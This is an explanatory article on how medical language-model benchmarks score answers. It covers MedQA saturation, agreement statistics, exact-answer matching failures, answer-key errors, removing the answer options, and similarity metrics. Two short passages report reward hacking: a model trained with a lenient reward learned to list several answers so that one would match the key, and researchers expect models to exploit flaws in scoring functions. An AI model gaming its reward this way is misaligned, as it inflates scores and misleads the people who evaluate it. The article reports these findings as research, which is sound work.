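# Grading long explanatory answers from language models in medicine

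## Exam questions, long answers and how agreement between graders is measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to different AI systems under the same conditions, together with a rule for scoring the responses. Medical benchmarks cover diagnosis, treatment and the science behind them. Most systems tested on them today are large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers report the scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to track progress.

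The value of a score depends a good deal on the kind of response the question calls for. A multiple-choice question lists possible answers, usually four or five, and the model returns a letter. A short-answer question has no options and asks for a word, phrase or number, such as the name of a disease or a dose. For both types, the benchmark has an answer key containing the answers that count as correct, and a computer can compare the response with it, though less easily for words than for letters. A long-answer question asks for several sentences that explain, advise or reason. The response makes several claims, some of which may be right and others wrong, and it may leave out something the patient needed to know.

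A question can look open-ended but have only a few possible answers. In PubMedQA, a benchmark built on research abstracts, models judge whether an abstract supports a given conclusion, and the answer is always yes, no or maybe. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) left PubMedQA out of the part of *From Small to Large* that tested models without showing them the answer options, because hiding the options does not change the fact that the answer must be one of those three.

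### MedQA and its saturation

MedQA is one of the main benchmarks for testing language models in medicine. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, compiled it from professional medical board exams in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The English part has 12,723 questions, of which 1,273 form the test set. A typical question describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis or the next step in management. The best method they tried used one program to retrieve documents and another to read them, and it got 36.7% of the English test questions right.

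Scores then rose fast. In 2022 OpenAI's Codex reached 60.2%, just above the 60% that a human candidate needs to pass. In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5%, about level with the 87% that Nananukul and Kejriwal treat as expert human performance. When Nananukul and Kejriwal ran their own tests in September 2026, two models tied for the top score of 94.7%, and a model small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware got 91.9%. About two weeks later, in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 28 model configurations on all 1,273 test questions. The best scored 96.86%, or 40 wrong answers.

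The first perfect score came shortly before both of these tests. On 8 September, Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that Darwin had scored 100%. Darwin is a model from OpenEvidence, which makes a medical search engine and chatbot for clinicians. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly, while Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%. These figures are not comparable with the 96.86% from October, because 660 questions is only about half of the official test set. They do show that leading models have little room left to improve on these questions. A score of 99.7% means two mistakes and 99.1% means six. Only six questions therefore separate the first of these four models from the last, and a few errors in the answer key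 would be enough to change their ranking.

Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that only the licensing-exam set is saturated. The best score they found on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, was 83.8%, compared with 90% for human experts. On PubMedQA, the best model of 2026 scored 81.6%, barely above GPT-4's 81.2% in 2023. Even so, all twelve models in the main comparison correctly answered the same 47% of questions across the four benchmarks, so those questions can no longer distinguish one model from another.

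The models behind such scores may have seen the questions before, since MedQA is public and many websites copy it. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested this by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the hidden question. The strongest models managed this for about one question in four. That is a lot for a detailed patient story, although a capable model may sometimes infer the question from unusual options without remembering it. Familiarity did help, as models scored an average of 7.4 percentage points higher in multiple choice on questions they could reconstruct. But it cannot account for most of the score, because questions that a model both reconstructed and answered correctly never made up more than 25.2% of the total. For every model, the largest group was questions it answered correctly but could not reconstruct.

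The multiple-choice format is a bigger worry than the possibility that models have memorised the questions. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that models had seen its exam questions, but concluded that standard multiple-choice scores do not reliably reflect medical competence, because guessing strategies and biases towards certain answers can inflate them. Accuracy also drops steeply when researchers remove the options. Freyer and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their own test, in which they supply four candidate answers and assume that the information given is enough to choose between them. A real patient record, however, may not contain enough information to decide.

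### What people ask, and what they get back

Patients and clinicians ask questions without listing four possible answers, as an exam does. In *Poll* (2026), a survey by the US health policy organisation KFF, 32% of US adults said they had turned to an AI chatbot for health information in the past year, as many as use social media for it. Most of them wanted quick advice. *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, from NORC, the research organisation at the University of Chicago, reports the biggest increases among first-time users and adults aged 45 and older. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, describes uses that range from working out a diagnosis without a doctor to understanding lab results. Nearly all of these users find the information helpful, but that is weak evidence of quality, because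 a patient who does not know what a complete answer would contain cannot notice what is missing.

US clinicians also sent OpenEvidence over 40 million queries in 30 days, according to a company figure in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. They receive answers in prose. The company released three other models alongside Darwin, and one of them, Snow, spends about five minutes on several rounds of searching before it returns a full report. TechTarget noted that OpenEvidence qualified its own perfect score by saying that benchmarks test the model alone, whereas in practice an answer is good if it helps a physician make a better decision.

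### One question about ibuprofen

Take a 72-year-old woman on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, who asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. An examiner could turn her problem into a multiple-choice question by listing four painkillers and asking which one she should avoid. As a short-answer question, it has a one-word key: "No". A chatbot would more likely give her a long answer, such as this one, Answer A:

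> Avoid ibuprofen while you are taking warfarin. Taking the two together raises your risk of bleeding. Paracetamol is usually a safer choice for a sore knee. Keep to the dose on the label.

Everything in Answer A is sound. Warfarin blocks the recycling of vitamin K, which the liver needs to make several clotting proteins. Ibuprofen reduces clotting in a different way, by interfering with platelets, the cell fragments that plug a damaged vessel, and it can also cause stomach bleeding. The US prescribing information for warfarin lists ibuprofen among the drugs that increase the risk of bleeding.

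Answer A nevertheless omits two things that a safe and complete answer had to include. One is the warning in the UK product information for paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) that prolonged regular use may strengthen the effect of warfarin, although occasional doses have no significant effect. Clinics monitor warfarin with a blood test, the international normalised ratio (INR), in which a higher value means slower clotting, and regular paracetamol can raise it. Somebody with a sore knee may well take paracetamol every day for weeks, so she could follow Answer A exactly, never exceed the labelled dose, and still end up with an INR that is too high.

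Answer A also mentions none of the warning signs of bleeding. The US medication guide for warfarin lists red or black stools and unexplained bruises among the reasons to contact a healthcare provider right away.

Answer A is correct if graded on its overall advice. But a grader who looks for the INR warning will mark it down, while another may think the warning is unnecessary for a few days' use. Physicians disagree about such things, so any method of grading long answers needs a check on the graders. The usual check is to have two graders mark the same responses and count how often they agree.

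### Measuring agreement

Suppose a physician and a model judge (a language model that grades the responses of language models) each give 100 verdicts on the same set of answers. Each verdict is either "met" or "not met" for one criterion, such as "warns that regular paracetamol can raise the INR". The numbers are invented, but far more verdicts are "met" than "not met", as one would expect when the answers are mostly good.

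| | Model judge: met | Model judge: not met | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Physician: met** | 75 | 5 | 80 |
| **Physician: not met** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the physician agree, here (75 + 10) / 100 = 85%. It is simple to understand but easy to overrate, because a judge that marked every criterion "met" without reading anything would still agree with this physician 80% of the time.

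Chance-corrected agreement is an attempt to deal with this. The statistician first estimates how much agreement the graders' marking habits would produce by luck, and then works out how far the observed agreement exceeds that, as a share of the most it could have exceeded it:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The difficulty lies in estimating the luck. For his kappa, the psychologist Jacob Cohen imagined two graders who hand out verdicts at random, each at their own usual rate. The physician marks 80% of criteria "met" and the model judge 85%, so by luck both would say "met" in 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 of cases and both "not met" in 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03. Chance agreement is 0.71, and

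kappa = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.14 / 0.29 = 0.48.

The statistician Kilem Gwet thought that this overstates luck when one verdict dominates. Two graders who both say "met" most of the time may be doing so because most criteria really are met, and not because they are guessing. His coefficient AC1 starts from the average rate of "met" verdicts, here (0.80 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.825, and puts chance agreement at 2 × 0.825 × (1 − 0.825) = 0.289. This quantity is at its highest, 0.5, when verdicts split evenly, and shrinks towards zero as they become one-sided. So

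AC1 = (0.85 − 0.289) / (1 − 0.289) = 0.561 / 0.711 = 0.79.

Macro F1 does not correct for chance agreement. An F1 score measures how well two graders agree on one verdict. It is twice the number of times both graders gave that verdict to the same item, divided by the sum of the times each grader gave it. For "met" it is 2 × 75 / (80 + 85) = 0.91, and for "not met" it is 2 × 10 / (20 + 15) = 0.57. Macro F1 is the simple average of the two, 0.74. The rarer verdict counts as much as the common one, which matters in medicine because the rare "not met" often marks a missing warning.

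Correct calculations on the same 100 verdicts give agreement figures of 85%, 0.48, 0.79 and 0.74. On a widely used scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, 0.48 is "moderate" agreement and 0.79 is "substantial". An author could therefore make the model judge look better by reporting only the higher coefficient.

None of these statistics suits every purpose. Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all verdicts are the same, because a few disagreements then lower it sharply. AC1 can be misleadingly high in the same situation. The judge that marks everything "met" gets a kappa of 0 and a macro F1 of 0.44, but an AC1 of 0.76, almost as high as that of the judge in the table. A high AC1 alone is therefore weak evidence that a judge grades safety warnings reliably.

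Two further measures turn up often in medical studies. The intraclass correlation is for numerical scores, such as marks from 1 to 5, and estimates the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the responses, with the rest coming from the graders and from noise. Sensitivity and specificity are for cases where one grader's verdicts count as the truth: with the physician as the reference, the model judge has a sensitivity of 75/80, or 94%, for criteria that are met, and a specificity of 10/20, or 50%, which means that it passed half of the failures the physician found. (Studies of error detection usually treat the error as the thing to find, in which case that 50% is the sensitivity, also known as recall.)

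The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of model judges. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with clinical experts on German hospital texts. In one task, which was to find errors in letters to cancer patients, the judge with the highest recall (0.90) had the lowest AC1 (0.52).

Figures from different studies can therefore be compared only if they use the same statistic. Pakull and colleagues quote three earlier results on how well model judges agree with people: 0.818 with human raters on summaries of health records, 0.47 between a jury of models and clinicians across a range of clinical tasks, and 93.2% with clinicians on whether single statements were true. The 93.2% is a raw percentage, so it can't be ranked against the 0.47, just as the 85% in the table above can't be ranked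 against the 0.48.

Using the same statistic is necessary but not always enough. Suppose the physician and the model judge had agreed on 45 "met" and 40 "not met" verdicts, with the same 15 disagreements as before. Raw agreement would still be 85%, but kappa would be 0.70 instead of 0.48, only because the verdicts are more evenly split. Pakull and colleagues make the same point about criteria of differing difficulty, and they compare each judge's coefficient with the agreement among human experts on the same items. The 0.47 looks much better by that comparison, because the clinicians in that study agreed with one another even less.

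## How exact-answer scoring works, and how it fails on short medical answers

Exact-answer scoring marks a response correct only if it exactly matches an entry in the answer key. For the short-answer version of the ibuprofen question, the key is "No". A model might reply "no.", "No, she should avoid it" or "Ibuprofen is unsafe with warfarin". All three are right, but a computer that compares characters rejects them all. Even "no." differs from the key in its small letter and full stop. Benchmark developers therefore tidy the response before comparing it.

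### From response to mark

Exact-answer scoring usually has four steps. The prompt restricts the output, for instance to a single letter or a form with named fields. A program then extracts the answer from the model's output, normalises it by removing differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing, and compares the result with the answer key.

Extraction goes wrong even when the answer is one letter. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, assembled 30 open medical benchmarks and tested 61 models. In early trials they noticed that models lost marks after choosing the right option, because the response was not in the expected format. Small models and models fine-tuned on medical text did this most, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a concise answer. The team wrote an answer-matching function that works through these steps:

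1. Strip leftover reasoning and other known extras, and normalise capitals, punctuation and spacing.
2. Check whether only the option's letter or number remains.
3. Check whether the response starts with the letter, followed by the text of the option.
4. Search for the answer near phrases such as "the answer is" or "in conclusion".
5. Search for the letter near the end of the response, ignoring negated mentions such as "not C".
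6. Search for the exact text of the correct option in the first or last sentence, again with no negation nearby.

Suppose the correct answer to the multiple-choice version of the ibuprofen question is B, ibuprofen. "B" passes at step 2, "B. Ibuprofen" at step 3 and "I think the answer is B" at step 4. But Warner and colleagues list some known failures. A response that gives the right answer only in the middle of a paragraph counts as wrong. So does "A. Ibuprofen", where the letter is wrong and the text is right. They expect more failures to appear when developers use the function to reward models during training, since a model can learn to exploit a flaw in the scoring.

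Numerical answers need a separate scoring rule. For medical calculations, Medmarks accepts a decimal result within 5% of the reference answer but requires an exact match for dates, durations and clinical scores.

One way to catch more correct answers is to accept any response that contains the key. But if the key is "no", this rule can accept "I do not know", because "not" and "know" both contain those letters. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) found a less obvious problem when they trained a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, with a rule of this kind as its reward. The model learned to give several answers where the prompt asked for one, which raised its chance of including the key. Under a model judge that rejected such lists, its score on short answers fell from 43.2% before training to 25.2% after.

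Exact-answer scoring still has advantages. Once the scoring function is written, marking costs almost nothing. By contrast, Nananukul and Kejriwal paid about $105 for a model judge to grade free-text responses in two experiments, while the twelve models' answers in one of those experiments cost less than $19. Exact-answer scoring also always gives the same stored response the same mark, and there is no grader to validate. Epstein (2026) kept model judges out of the scoring in *AusClinBench* partly because researchers rarely report how a judge itself fails.

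### A benchmark of Australian rules

AusClinBench is a good test of exact-answer scoring because its questions are about as well suited to an answer key as medical questions can be. Daniel Epstein, an Australian general practitioner, wrote 142 questions about rules that clinicians in Australia must follow. They cover subsidised medicines, billing, the duties set by the medical regulator, vaccination and screening, and symptoms that call for urgent action. Epstein tested 28 models between July and October 2026.

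Each model answered each question twice, once from the question alone and once with the text of the governing rule supplied. If the model was wrong without the rule but right with it, Epstein called the error a recall failure. If it was wrong both times, he called the error a reasoning failure, because the model was given the rule and still did not apply it correctly.

A model fills in a form and scores only if every field matches the answer key. In one published example, a medical practice wants to put three genuine, unpaid Google reviews from patients on its website. The model must state whether the law permits this and give the maximum penalty for an individual. The key is "false" and 60000. A model that correctly answers that the law forbids the reviews but gives the wrong penalty scores nothing. Without the text of the law, 12 of the 28 models got both fields right, and with it all 28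 did. The form also lets a model decline to answer, which is counted separately and never as correct.

In the final release, accuracy without the rule ranged from 51.5% for Llama 4 Maverick to 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. Most errors were recall failures. But in a release from early September, 168 of 3,042 pairs of answers (5.5%) were marked wrong both times, and Epstein inspected the questions behind most of them by hand. Models had often given the correct answer in a form that didn't match the key. One wrote "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb", and another wrote "only if clinically necessary" instead of "clinically necessary". A third typed the range 2–6 with a longer dash than the one in the key.

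Eleven questions had free-text keys of this kind. Epstein first gave two of them a closed list of options, then did the same for the other nine and reran every model on those nine. With the same scoring rule, the number of pairs wrong under both conditions fell from 107 to 16 on the nine questions.

Epstein applied a mechanical normaliser to the original responses, ignoring case, underscores, types of dash and leading articles, but it recovered only 25 of the 107 pairs. Most of the others differed from the key by paraphrase, which Epstein believes only a human can judge. The results therefore do not establish that 91 correct answers were marked wrong.

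The remaining improvement has two possible causes, both introduced by the conversion. A model choosing from a list can no longer lose the mark for its wording. It can also guess, or recognise an answer it could not have produced. The chance of guessing a converted field correctly rose from zero to between 1.3% and 25%. On one converted question, the share of models that were right without the rule rose from 0% to 96%, which either cause could explain. To separate the two, someone would have to mark the original free-text answers for meaning. The 25 recovered pairs give only a minimum estimate of the effect of wording.

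One of the converted questions was still hard even with the list. It depends on a rule that applies "unless there are exceptional circumstances", and 13 of the 28 models answered that no exception applies, even with that text supplied.

Changing the format of nine questions affected the conclusions as well as the scores. Reasoning failures across the whole benchmark fell from 5.5% to 2.5% of pairs, so more than half of the apparent failures to apply a rule disappeared. Every model gained between 0.3 and 4.8 points on questions without the rule. Before the change, the cheap Gemini 3.8 Flash was statistically indistinguishable from all of the more expensive models, but afterwards it was clearly behind the top two.

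Taveekitworachai and colleagues provide a cleaner measure of how much literal matching lowers scores, because they marked the same short answers in two ways. One method compared each answer with the key, ignoring only capitalization, and the other used a model judge to check whether the meaning matched. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.9% by the first method and 49.2% by the second, with no list to help it in either case. The judge may have been wrong in places, but it was instructed to reject answers that were vague or hedged between several possibilities, so leniency is unlikely to explain a gap of 38 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored higher than Pro under literal matching but slightly lower under the model judge.

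### Keys that are wrong, outdated or too narrow

Better matching doesn't help when the answer key is wrong. One AusClinBench question is about acute rheumatic fever, which can damage the heart valves. Patients take antibiotics for years to prevent it from returning, and the question asks for the minimum time an Aboriginal teenager with one past episode and no heart disease should take them. Epstein took the answer, ten years or until age 21, from a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline had changed in 2020 to five years after the last episode or until 21, whichever is longer.

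Under the old key, 19 of the 28 models were marked wrong for giving the current rule, and eight were marked right for giving the 2017 rule. The benchmark's automated check fetched each source again and confirmed that the quoted sentence was still there. It missed the problem, presumably because the 2017 article still contained the outdated sentence after a new guideline had replaced the rule. The half of the test that supplied the rule took it from the same article, so that half was useless too. Epstein corrected the key in October and rescored the stored answers without running any model again, which is an advantage of repeatable scoring.

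The correction moved each model's accuracy by only 0.7 points, but a change that small can matter when a conclusion depends on a threshold. Epstein had planned to declare that models fail if the leading model's entire 95% confidence interval lay below a set accuracy, which was eventually 95%. GPT-6 Astra Pro answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, and its interval ran from 87.1% to 96.0%, so the result was undecided. If the answer keys for two of those 127 questions turned out to be wrong, the verdict would change to "models fail". One general practitioner wrote all the keys, and no independent clinician has reviewed them yet.

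Agreement among models is a poor way to find errors in an answer key. Most models were right and the key was wrong on the rheumatic fever question, but on a billing question eight of nine models agreed on an answer that contradicted the official source.

An answer key can also require a definite answer when the evidence doesn't support one. Epstein included five vaccination questions on which the guideline makes no recommendation, so the correct response is that the evidence is insufficient. In 115 of 140 answers (82%), models recommended something anyway. Each question was paired with one on the same topic that the guideline does settle, and models answered both correctly in only 23 of 140 pairs. Five questions from one field are too few to estimate how often models do this in medicine generally. But an ordinary answer key could not have revealed the problem, because its correct answers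 are all definite. It is also not always obvious which questions are unsettled, and Epstein moved one vaccination question from the unsettled group to the settled one between runs.

Older and more widely used benchmarks have similar defects. Nananukul and Kejriwal found 107 of 3,076 questions that all twelve of their main models got wrong. On 94 of them, at least eight models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. Some had garbled options, and one referred to a figure missing from the dataset.

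They then asked a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, to audit 612 questions without seeing the other models' answers. A second model, instructed to defend the published key, reviewed every objection, and an objection stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key. Objections stood for 65 of the 107 questions that every model had missed, 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and none of the 60 that every model had answered correctly.

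The audit classed only 22 of the 125 disputed keys as wrong and three as outdated. In the other 100 cases, the question was ambiguous or flawed, or another option was equally defensible. This suggests that accepting only one answer is a bigger problem than mistakes in the key, though no clinician has confirmed the audit. Removing all 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged, so these defects affect the interpretation of a score more than the ranking of models.

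### Taking the options away

In the same study, Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models 2,576 questions with and without the answer options. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a set of cases written for exam preparation. Without the options, mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and individual models lost between 23.9 and 40.0 percentage points. Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that a substantial part of a multiple-choice score reflects the ability to use the options rather than medical knowledge.

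A stronger reading is that the models know only about half of the answers. This is true only if the multiple-choice score is inflated and the score without options is about right.

There is good evidence for the inflation. A model that knows 50.9% of the answers and guesses at random among four options on the rest would score 50.9 + 49.1/4 = 63.2%, so pure guessing could account for 12 of the 31 points. Models can do better than guess, because the options contain hints. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, showed three models the options without the question, and they typically picked the right one 40–50% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. If hints worked as well on the questions that a model cannot otherwise answer, it might get 45% of those right, which would raise its score to 73%. This rough calculation shows how most of the gap could arise without any change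 in what the model knows.

The score without options is harder to trust. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options without rewording the questions. One MedMCQA question asks for "the true statement" about a particular milk tooth. Only one of the four options is correct, but hundreds of statements would be correct once the options are removed.

Two other teams used language models to screen such questions and reword the usable ones to stand alone. Both kept nearly all of the MedQA questions: Taveekitworachai and colleagues kept 1,233 of 1,273, and Cocchieri and colleagues kept 1,259. Their results differed widely on MedMCQA, where Taveekitworachai and colleagues kept 2,180 of 6,150 questions (35%) and Cocchieri and colleagues kept about 3,000 of 4,183 (roughly 72%), although the teams used different parts of the dataset.

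Accuracy on MedQA still fell from 88.0% to 59.3%, a loss of 28.7 points, compared with 35.6 on MedMCQA. It should hardly have changed if unsuitable questions explained the whole drop. Such questions may explain why MedMCQA fell further, but they leave most of the drop unexplained.

Even a question that makes sense without options may have several good answers. Taveekitworachai and colleagues rescored ranked lists of answers from one of their models against a version of MedQA to which experts had added more valid answers. Out of 1,149 questions, the original key had marked the model's lists correct on 233. Another 43 lists had been marked wrong only because the valid answer they contained was not in the key.

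Nananukul and Kejriwal used a model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, to decide whether each free-text answer matched the key. They hired a licensed veterinarian to review 50 of its verdicts. The reviewer agreed with 49 and called the other borderline, a case where the judge had accepted "DNA damage" when the key specified breaks in double-stranded DNA. The reviewer found no mistake among 25 rejected answers. With a sample that small, up to about 12% of all rejections could still be wrong, but correcting even that many would restore only about six points, so the judge's misreadings account for only a small part of the lost points. The review did not settle whether the key was too narrow, because the judge only had to match answers to the key and could do that perfectly while rejecting a sound alternative.

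The models also wrote much less when they had no options. Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens (pieces of text, including the prompt) per question in multiple choice and about 530 without options. Part of the drop comes from shorter prompts, and the multiple-choice total includes PubMedQA, whose questions come with abstracts. But Qwen 3.5 9B and the two medical models, MedGemma 4B and 27B, had both the largest drops in token use, by a factor of nine to eleven, and the largest losses in accuracy. The paper suggests that medical training makes models more dependent on options. The models may instead have lost accuracy because they reasoned less before answering, and this experiment can't show which explanation is right.

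Results from the two teams that screened and reworded their questions look quite different. In Cocchieri and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS-120B all stayed above 80% without options, and small models often did better without them. Their marking was more generous. One model judge matched each free answer to the nearest option, and a second could accept a valid answer that matched none. A medical specialist checked 200 of the second judge's verdicts and found about 81% fully correct and another 7% partly acceptable. The questions were also easier on average, because they included sets from MMLU, a general exam benchmark. Such choices can greatly change the results for the same model. MedGemma 4B lost 40.0 points in the study by Nananukul and Kejriwal, whereas Taveekitworachai and colleagues measured 37.1% with options and 43.2% without.

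In all three studies, the larger models do worse without answer options. The size of the drop varies too much between studies for 50.9% to serve as an estimate of models' knowledge.

### How the format changes the score

Smaller changes to a question also affect the result. Warner and colleagues shuffled the options in most of their multiple-choice benchmarks and found that scores changed, especially for small models. On M-ARC, a set of 100 questions on which inflexible reasoning leads to wrong answers, Grok 4's score varied by 11 points between runs with different option orders and by only 2 when the order stayed the same. Shuffling the options in the MedBullets questions while adding a fifth, incorrect one lowered scores.

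Cocchieri and colleagues tested this more systematically by asking each question in seven ways. Two were the standard and open versions. The other five moved the correct answer to position D, removed the option letters, used Roman numerals, asked for the three incorrect options, or replaced the correct answer with "None of the provided options". GPT-5-mini, the most reliable model, had an average accuracy of 84.4% but got all seven versions right for only 58.0% of questions. MedGemma 4B averaged 52.1% and got all seven right for 3.3%.

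These figures look worse than they are, because a model has seven chances to fail. If GPT-5-mini's errors were spread at random, it would get all seven versions right only about 30% of the time. The version that removes the correct answer, which caused the largest drop in accuracy, is also a harder question. An exam asks for the best of four options, and when the best is removed, the second best may still be reasonable.

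Format has especially large effects on the scores of medical reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. Taveekitworachai and colleagues tested several on multiple-choice questions and on the screened short-answer versions, this time using a model to grade the short answers. AlphaMed, which was trained on multiple-choice questions, scored 40.5% with options and 9.5% without. With a prompt to reason step by step, its score without options rose to 24.5%. Changing the prompt adds no medical knowledge, so the lower score must have understated the model's knowledge.

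Format can also lower a multiple-choice score. Qwen2.5 7B, the general model from which AlphaMed was built, scored 43.2% on short answers but 13.4% on multiple choice, which is below what random guessing would earn on those benchmarks. A score below chance suggests that the scoring program often failed to find an answer in the response. When prompted to reason step by step, the model scored 31.2% on multiple choice.

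The team then trained two copies of Qwen2.5 7B on worked solutions to questions from the same collection, one to answer multiple choice and the other to give ranked lists of possible answers. The multiple-choice copy scored 39.6% on multiple choice, 48.0% on short answers and 57.7% on lists. The list copy scored 48.9% on lists but only 10.7% on multiple choice and 1.2% on short answers. It kept producing lists whatever the prompt asked for, and the scoring program could not extract an answer from them. Its short-answer score alone would therefore greatly understate its medical knowledge.

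## Why an explanation cannot be matched against a fixed list of answers

Epstein could fix the badly keyed questions in AusClinBench by giving models a closed list of options, because each answer was a short phrase. Nobody can write such a list for an explanation, because too many answers are acceptable and an answer that suits one patient may not suit another.

### What the key would have to contain

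A complete answer to the woman on warfarin makes about five points: the three main ones in Answer A (avoid ibuprofen, the bleeding risk, paracetamol instead) and the two it omits (the INR warning and the signs of bleeding). Suppose each point has only four acceptable wordings, which is a very low estimate, and the points can come in any order. The wordings can be chosen in 4⁵ = 1,024 ways and the points ordered in 5! = 120 ways, so the answer key would need 1,024 × 120 = 122,880 entries. Allowing one optional remark, such as advice to rest the knee, raises the total to just over three million if the remark also has four wordings and can go anywhere among the five points.

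The number alone does not rule out a fixed list, because a key that listed the wordings of each point separately would need only 20 entries, and a program could search for them in any order. Claim checking and rubrics also start from the idea of checking each point separately. But the grader then has to recognise a point in words that nobody listed, which exact-answer scoring can't do even for short responses. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), five models filled in the missing words on German medical flashcards. Physicians then graded 3,040 of the cards, on which no model had reproduced the reference answer character for character. Strict matching would have given every model zero on these cards, but the physicians marked 59.2% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correct.

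An answer key also allows only two verdicts, right or wrong, but a long answer can be partly right. A chatbot might tell the woman to avoid ibuprofen because it stops her body from absorbing warfarin, which is good advice with a false reason. The physicians working with Philipp and colleagues had to mark an answer incorrect if it contained a factual error or lacked necessary information, so this one would fail. Most raters for *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025), a collection of medical questions with free-text answers and expert ratings, could give half marks. This is fairer, but a half mark can mean either a harmless slip or a missing warning.

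Whether an answer is complete also depends on the person asking, and people leave out facts that matter. The woman did not say whether she wants one tablet tonight or relief for months of arthritis, and the INR warning clearly matters only in the second case. She also did not say whether the knee had swollen suddenly, which in someone on warfarin can mean bleeding into the joint. A careful physician might ask about these things before advising her. The right answer can also vary by place. For *AfriMed-QA*, Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) collected 15,275 questions from contributors in 16 countries, most of them African. They point out that the right age for a vaccine can depend on when a community can get it, and that the right treatment can depend on which drugs and equipment a clinic has.

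Competent physicians differ even when they have the same facts. Ten physicians in the flashcard study judged the same short answers with the reference answer in front of them, and their average pairwise kappa was 0.61. Benchmark developers can avoid some of this disagreement by dropping questions that have several good answers. Arias-Duart, Martin-Torres and colleagues (2025) did so in *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering*, after using a language model to turn Spanish exam questions into open ones. Their reviewers' main objection was that an answer could differ from the key and still be valid. The exclusion removed 961 of 3,730 questions, about one in four. The remaining questions are easier to score, but a test made only of them measures little of how a model handles choices between reasonable alternatives.

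### Similarity to a reference answer

The first attempt to fix this replaced the answer key with a single good answer, written or approved by an expert. A program calculates how similar each response is to this reference answer, so a response has to be close to it but no longer identical.

The oldest of these measures count shared words. BLEU comes from machine translation. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in *ROUGE* (2004), was built to compare computer-written summaries with human ones. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, uses single words:

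precision = shared words / words in the response

recall = shared words / words in the reference answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A repeated word counts as shared only as many times as it occurs in the text where it is less frequent. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words in the same way. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps.

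If the reference answer is "Ibuprofen is not safe with warfarin" and a model responds "Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin", all five words of the response appear in the reference. Precision is 5/5, recall is 5/6, and F1 is 0.91. ROUGE-L is also 0.91 and ROUGE-2 is 0.67, even though the response is wrong and dangerous. The correct response "Avoid that painkiller while taking your blood thinner" scores zero on all three metrics because it shares no words with the reference.

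Longer texts do not solve the problem. Suppose a physician turns Answer A into a reference answer by adding the two missing warnings at the end:

> You should avoid ibuprofen while you are taking warfarin because the combination raises your risk of bleeding. Paracetamol is usually safer for a sore knee, as long as you keep to the dose on the label. Regular use can raise your INR, so your clinic should know you are taking it. You should contact a doctor if you notice black stools or unexplained bruises.

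The full reference has 52 words, and 33 of them make up Answer A, so Answer A has a precision of 1, a recall of 33/52 and a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.78. Swapping "ibuprofen" and "paracetamol" in the full reference changes the advice to avoiding paracetamol and taking ibuprofen. The new text contains exactly the same words, so its ROUGE-1 score is a perfect 1.00. Its ROUGE-L score, which takes account of word order, is still 0.96.

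Real paraphrases rarely score zero. When Arias-Duart and colleagues had a language model reword other models' answers, ROUGE and BLEU scores changed little. They suggest this is because rewording usually keeps medical terms such as drug names. But the swap above keeps the drug names too, so a stable score is not evidence that the advice is right.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, tried to compare meanings instead of words. One of their examples has "people like foreign cars" as the reference. BLEU gives a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same thing. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects both the token and the words around it. The program then measures how closely two embeddings point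 in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions, and pairs each token with its nearest match in the other text:

precision = the average, over all tokens in the response, of the similarity to the nearest token in the reference answer

recall = the average, over all tokens in the reference answer, of the similarity to the nearest token in the response

F1 combines the two as before. "Painkiller" can now earn partial credit for "ibuprofen". But the score is an average over all tokens, so a missing "not" may barely change it. Developers can give rare words more weight, but this does not help because "not" is common.

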